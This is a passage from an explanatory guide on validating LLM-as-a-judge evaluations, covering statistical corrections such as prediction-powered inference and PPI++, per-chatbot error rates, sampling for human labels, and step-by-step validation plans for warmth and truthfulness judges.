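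Across 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt. They passed in 95 when Omar and colleagues counted the best of up to five prompts for each judge, but choosing the prompt on the same items favours the judge. One dataset also had the original image labels as an answer key. On that dataset, 8 of the 9 combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Judges that could pass with 300 items typically needed only about 110.

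The permitted loss grows as people disagree more, so the test becomes too easy when human agreement is very low. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once people's agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. Agreement on warmth can be that low. In the study of 25 chatbots, people's agreement on the responsiveness of single replies was 0.18, measured with a related coefficient. An evaluator whose raters agree this little should improve the question or collect more ratings per reply before using the test.

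### Correcting the judge's average

An evaluator who wants to know an average, such as the share of truthful answers, doesn't have to choose between people and a judge. People can rate a random sample, and the evaluator can use their ratings to correct the judge's average on the full set. A method called *prediction-powered inference* does this with one addition:

corrected average = judge's average on all items + (people's average − judge's average on the labelled items)

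Suppose a judge passes 73.5% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 300 of those answers, people pass 70% and the judge passes 73%, so the judge's pass rate is 3 points too high. The corrected estimate is 0.735 + (0.70 − 0.73) = 0.705.

The precision of that estimate depends on how often the judge and the people disagree, even when their errors nearly cancel out. If they disagree on 16% of the labelled answers, the difference between their verdicts has a variance of 0.16 − 0.03² ≈ 0.159, and the standard error is

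√(0.159 / 300 + 0.735 × 0.265 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0235

The 300 human labels alone would give an estimate of 0.70 with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300) ≈ 0.0265. Adding the judge narrows the margin of error from ±5.2 points to ±4.6, about as much as adding 80 human labels would. Grading another 90,000 answers with the judge would barely help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 300 labels.

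A refinement called PPI++ gets more out of the same data by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

corrected average = people's average + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the labelled items)

Setting λ to 1 gives the previous formula, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. In the example, the best λ is about 0.6. It gives an estimate of 0.703 with a standard error of about 0.021, which is as precise as an estimate from 470 human labels alone.

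If the judge grades a very large number of items, combining its scores with n human labels estimates the average human rating about as precisely as n / (1 − r²) human labels would alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's on individual items.

| Correlation with people | What 300 human labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 330 |
| 0.5 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 590 |
| 0.9 | 1,580 |

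Judges' ratings of responsiveness correlated with people's at about 0.42 for single replies. Adding a judge with that correlation to 300 human ratings would give an estimate about as precise as 360 human ratings alone. The judge would cost almost nothing to add, but it would replace few human raters.

### Correcting with the judge's error rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a different correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978. It reverses the formula that turns a true rate into a reported one:

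corrected rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The labelled answers in the example imply a sensitivity of about 0.91 and a specificity of about 0.68. The corrected rate is then (0.735 + 0.68 − 1) / 0.59, or about 0.708 with unrounded inputs. Its standard error is about 0.035, which is larger than the standard error from the human labels alone. The formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out the direct evidence that people passed 70% of a random sample.

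The method still works if the labelled set contains a different share of good answers from the full set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. The simple and tuned corrections need a random sample, or weights that make up for an uneven one. Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the labels. For the judge in the example, it gives about 120 untruthful answers and 180 truthful ones, where a random 300 would contain 90 and 210. The judge makes more mistakes on untruthful answers, so estimating its error rate on them takes more labels.

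They also showed that this correction beats human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. Even in the best case, where half the answers are good, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right about 85% of the time. None of seven judges was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, a different set of comparisons, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. This requirement doesn't apply to PPI++, which can give a poor judge almost no weight and rely on the human labels instead.

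### Why each chatbot needs its own labels

An evaluator comparing two chatbots might save money by measuring the judge's error rates on one chatbot's answers and applying them to both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the estimated difference, with a plus sign where the estimate favored Gemma.

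| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the comparison much worse, and its entire confidence interval was on the wrong side of zero. Mistral Large had a Youden's index of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by that index, so when the index is low, a small mismatch becomes a large error. Using separate labels for each model got the direction right but gave an estimate nearly three times the true gap, because no correction works well with a judge this poor.

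On mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judges' error rates didn't clearly differ between them. With the shared correction, Qwen still appeared to lead by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. PPI++ with separate labels gave a gap of about 1 point, with an interval that included zero. The safe plan when comparing two chatbots is therefore to label a separate sample for each. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's index for each chatbot and the difference between the two indices, with confidence intervals, and weakening the conclusion if either index is low or the two clearly differ.

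### Which texts people should rate

A random sample of answers is the simplest choice and gives unbiased averages, but it contains few examples of anything rare. An evaluator may need about 100 false answers to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share that a judge catches. If 5% of answers are false, a random sample would need about 2,000 answers to include that many.

The alternative is to oversample the answers that the judge flagged and then weight the results. Suppose the judge flags 500 of 10,000 answers as false, and people check 150 from each group:

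| Judge's verdict | Answers | Answers people check | False answers they find | Estimated false answers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 500 | 150 | 90 | 300 |
| Truthful | 9,500 | 150 | 6 | 380 |

In the checked sample, the judge caught 90 of 96 false answers, or 94%. In the full set it caught about 300 of 680, or 44%, because each checked answer in the second row, which the judge passed, represents many more answers than each one it flagged. Six missed errors are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the number of false answers the judge passed runs from about 180 to 800, so most of any extra checking should go to answers it passed.

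*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, used a sample of this kind to check its judge. The sample had similar numbers of facts with each label where possible, but some labels were too rare to fill their quota. The study states that the resulting agreement doesn't estimate agreement on the full test set.

For a judge of warmth, the scarce cases are often borderline, such as brisk but helpful replies. An evaluator can look for them where two judges disagree or where one judge changes its score between runs, and should report results for clear and borderline texts separately. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. The judge did much better where people agreed more, so a test using only clear cases would have overstated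 its performance.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a plan for spending a fixed budget. The judge rates everything, and people rate a subsample weighted toward the kinds of text where the judge predicts their ratings poorly. Kim also shows how to calculate the number of human ratings a study needs to detect a given effect.

People should rate without seeing the judge's verdict. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, had annotators label conversations independently, then showed them the judge's label and reasoning wherever they had disagreed with it. The annotators often found the judge's label acceptable. This second review helps find ambiguous cases, but the study warns against treating it as an independent measure of agreement, since a persuasive explanation can change a rater's mind.

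### Held-out texts and changes of judge

An evaluator who adjusts a judge's prompt until its ratings match the human labels has to test the final prompt on labelled items that weren't used for the adjustment. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%. On 100 labelled items, the best one would score about 87% by luck if their errors were independent. Texts used as worked examples in the prompt also have to stay out of the final test.

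The evaluator can reuse human labels to measure a new judge's error rates on the same texts. If the chatbot changes, however, its new replies need new human labels, because the judge may make different mistakes on them.

Because providers sometimes change hosted models without notice, the evaluator should also run a fixed set of labelled texts through the judge at regular intervals. This would reveal changes in the judge that could otherwise be mistaken for a decline in the chatbot's quality.

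### Two validation protocols

In June 2026, Norman and colleagues proposed a five-step "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol". In October, Google published its own guidance, which Lagonsin (2026) summarised for the news site IT Brief in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

| Check | Norman and colleagues | Google, according to Lagonsin |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | Lead with kappa or Krippendorff's alpha | Use a chance-corrected measure against experts |
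| Repeated runs | At least three, at temperature 0 and without stored responses | Several; widely varying scores suggest an ambiguous rubric |
| Order of answers | Show every pair in both orders | Mentioned as a known bias |
| Consistent but biased judges | If repeated runs agree above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 | Not mentioned |
| Range of material | At least two benchmarks, one about preference and one about correctness | Not mentioned |
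| Several judges | Not included | At least two models, and a separate evaluator for each criterion |

Norman and colleagues' steps and Google's advice would both catch a judge that labels everything "truthful". The steps are more specific, but an evaluator could complete them all on public benchmarks without collecting any human ratings of their own chatbot. Following Google's advice to compare the judge with experts comes closer to validating it for a particular use.

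Google recommends using multiple judges, partly so that teams can notice deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review. Disagreement between judges is a good warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because judges can share a bias. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for flattery, claims of emotion and similar behaviour. Replacing its judge with either of two others left the ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96. That doesn't show the ranking is right, and the paper also checked its judge against people.

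Human labels corrected errors better than voting in one comparison. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports on 14 judges that tended to accept invalid outputs. Majority voting left a maximum error of 14.8%. Rejecting an output whenever at least four judges objected reduced that to 2.8%, and a correction based on human labels for five models reduced it to 1.2%. The human labels took about 200 hours, so the voting rule may be good enough when a team doesn't have that much time.

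Fiedler's reporting checklist includes separate error rates for each system in a comparison, which neither protocol does. It also covers whether the results are raw or corrected, how many labels the correction used, and which sources of uncertainty the confidence intervals include. *Validating LLMs in social science* adds the definition of the construct, the exact prompt, the model version and settings, and how researchers handled missing answers. One study in its corpus discarded texts that triggered a content filter, and another repeated the request until the model gave a number. Either choice could bias a study of emotional conversations if the judge refuses the most distressing ones.

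### Validating a warmth judge

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its customer-service chatbot is warmer than the old one.

1. Define warmth as how strongly a reply suggests to a customer that the assistant means well. Recruit readers who resemble the customers, or ask the customers themselves.
2. Collect replies from both versions to the same 200 customer messages, chosen at random. Keep a separate set for developing the judge's prompt.
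3. Ask five readers to rate each reply from 1 to 5 with the conversation in view. Hide the version and the judge's score, and let readers mark more than one rating as reasonable.
4. Check how well the readers agree before looking at the judge. If even the average of five ratings is unreliable, rewrite the question and start again.
5. Give the judge the same question and context. Compare its scores with the readers' averages separately for each version, and check whether its errors depend on length, fluency or agreement with the customer.
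6. Edit some replies so that only their warmth changes and others so that only their length or formatting does. Have readers confirm the edits, then see whether the judge responds to the right ones.
7. Base the result on the readers' ratings, and use the judge to sharpen it with a correction fitted to each version.

If the readers' averages have a standard deviation of 0.8 between replies, the difference between the two versions will have a margin of error of about ±0.16 points. Adding scores from a judge that correlate at 0.5 with those averages would narrow the margin to about ±0.14. Using the same customer messages for both versions should narrow it further. If the company expects a difference of only 0.1, it needs more human ratings, however many replies the judge can score.

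### Validating a truthfulness judge

A truthfulness judge needs more work before anyone rates anything, because raters must share rules about what counts as false.

1. Decide how to treat hedges, misleading omissions, partly correct answers and refusals. Score abstentions separately from true answers.
2. Give the judge and the human checkers the same reference answer or source document. Have a qualified person check the references, since a wrong one can make the judge worse than having none.
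3. Run the judge on every answer. From each chatbot, draw random samples of the answers it flagged and the answers it passed.
4. Ask at least two qualified people to check each sampled answer without seeing the verdict. They should settle disagreements by looking for further evidence instead of taking a vote, and mark a claim as undecidable if the evidence runs out.
5. For each chatbot, report the share of false answers the judge catches and the share of true answers it wrongly flags. Weight the results to match the full set, and include confidence intervals.
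6. Correct each chatbot's score with its own labels before comparing them.

Planting known errors in correct answers produces more false examples with little effort, but these errors may be easier to spot than the ones a chatbot makes by itself. Missing them is therefore stronger evidence that a judge is bad than catching them is that it is good.

### When to rely on people alone

For a single comparison of a few hundred replies, having people rate them all is often simplest. The human ratings needed to validate a judge are already enough to make the comparison, and the judge adds only a little precision. A judge is more useful when a team has to screen thousands of conversations or repeat the same evaluation every week.

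People should also make the final decision when a single wrong verdict could cause serious harm, such as when approving a reply to a suicidal user. The judge can flag suspicious replies for a person to review, but no reply should be sent on its approval alone. The same applies to replies in a language where nobody has validated the judge, and to factual questions that it has neither a source nor the knowledge to answer. When two chatbots are being compared and the judge's Youden's index is close to zero for either one, the comparison should rest on human labels.

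And if a company wants to claim that its chatbot made customers feel cared for, it has to ask the customers.
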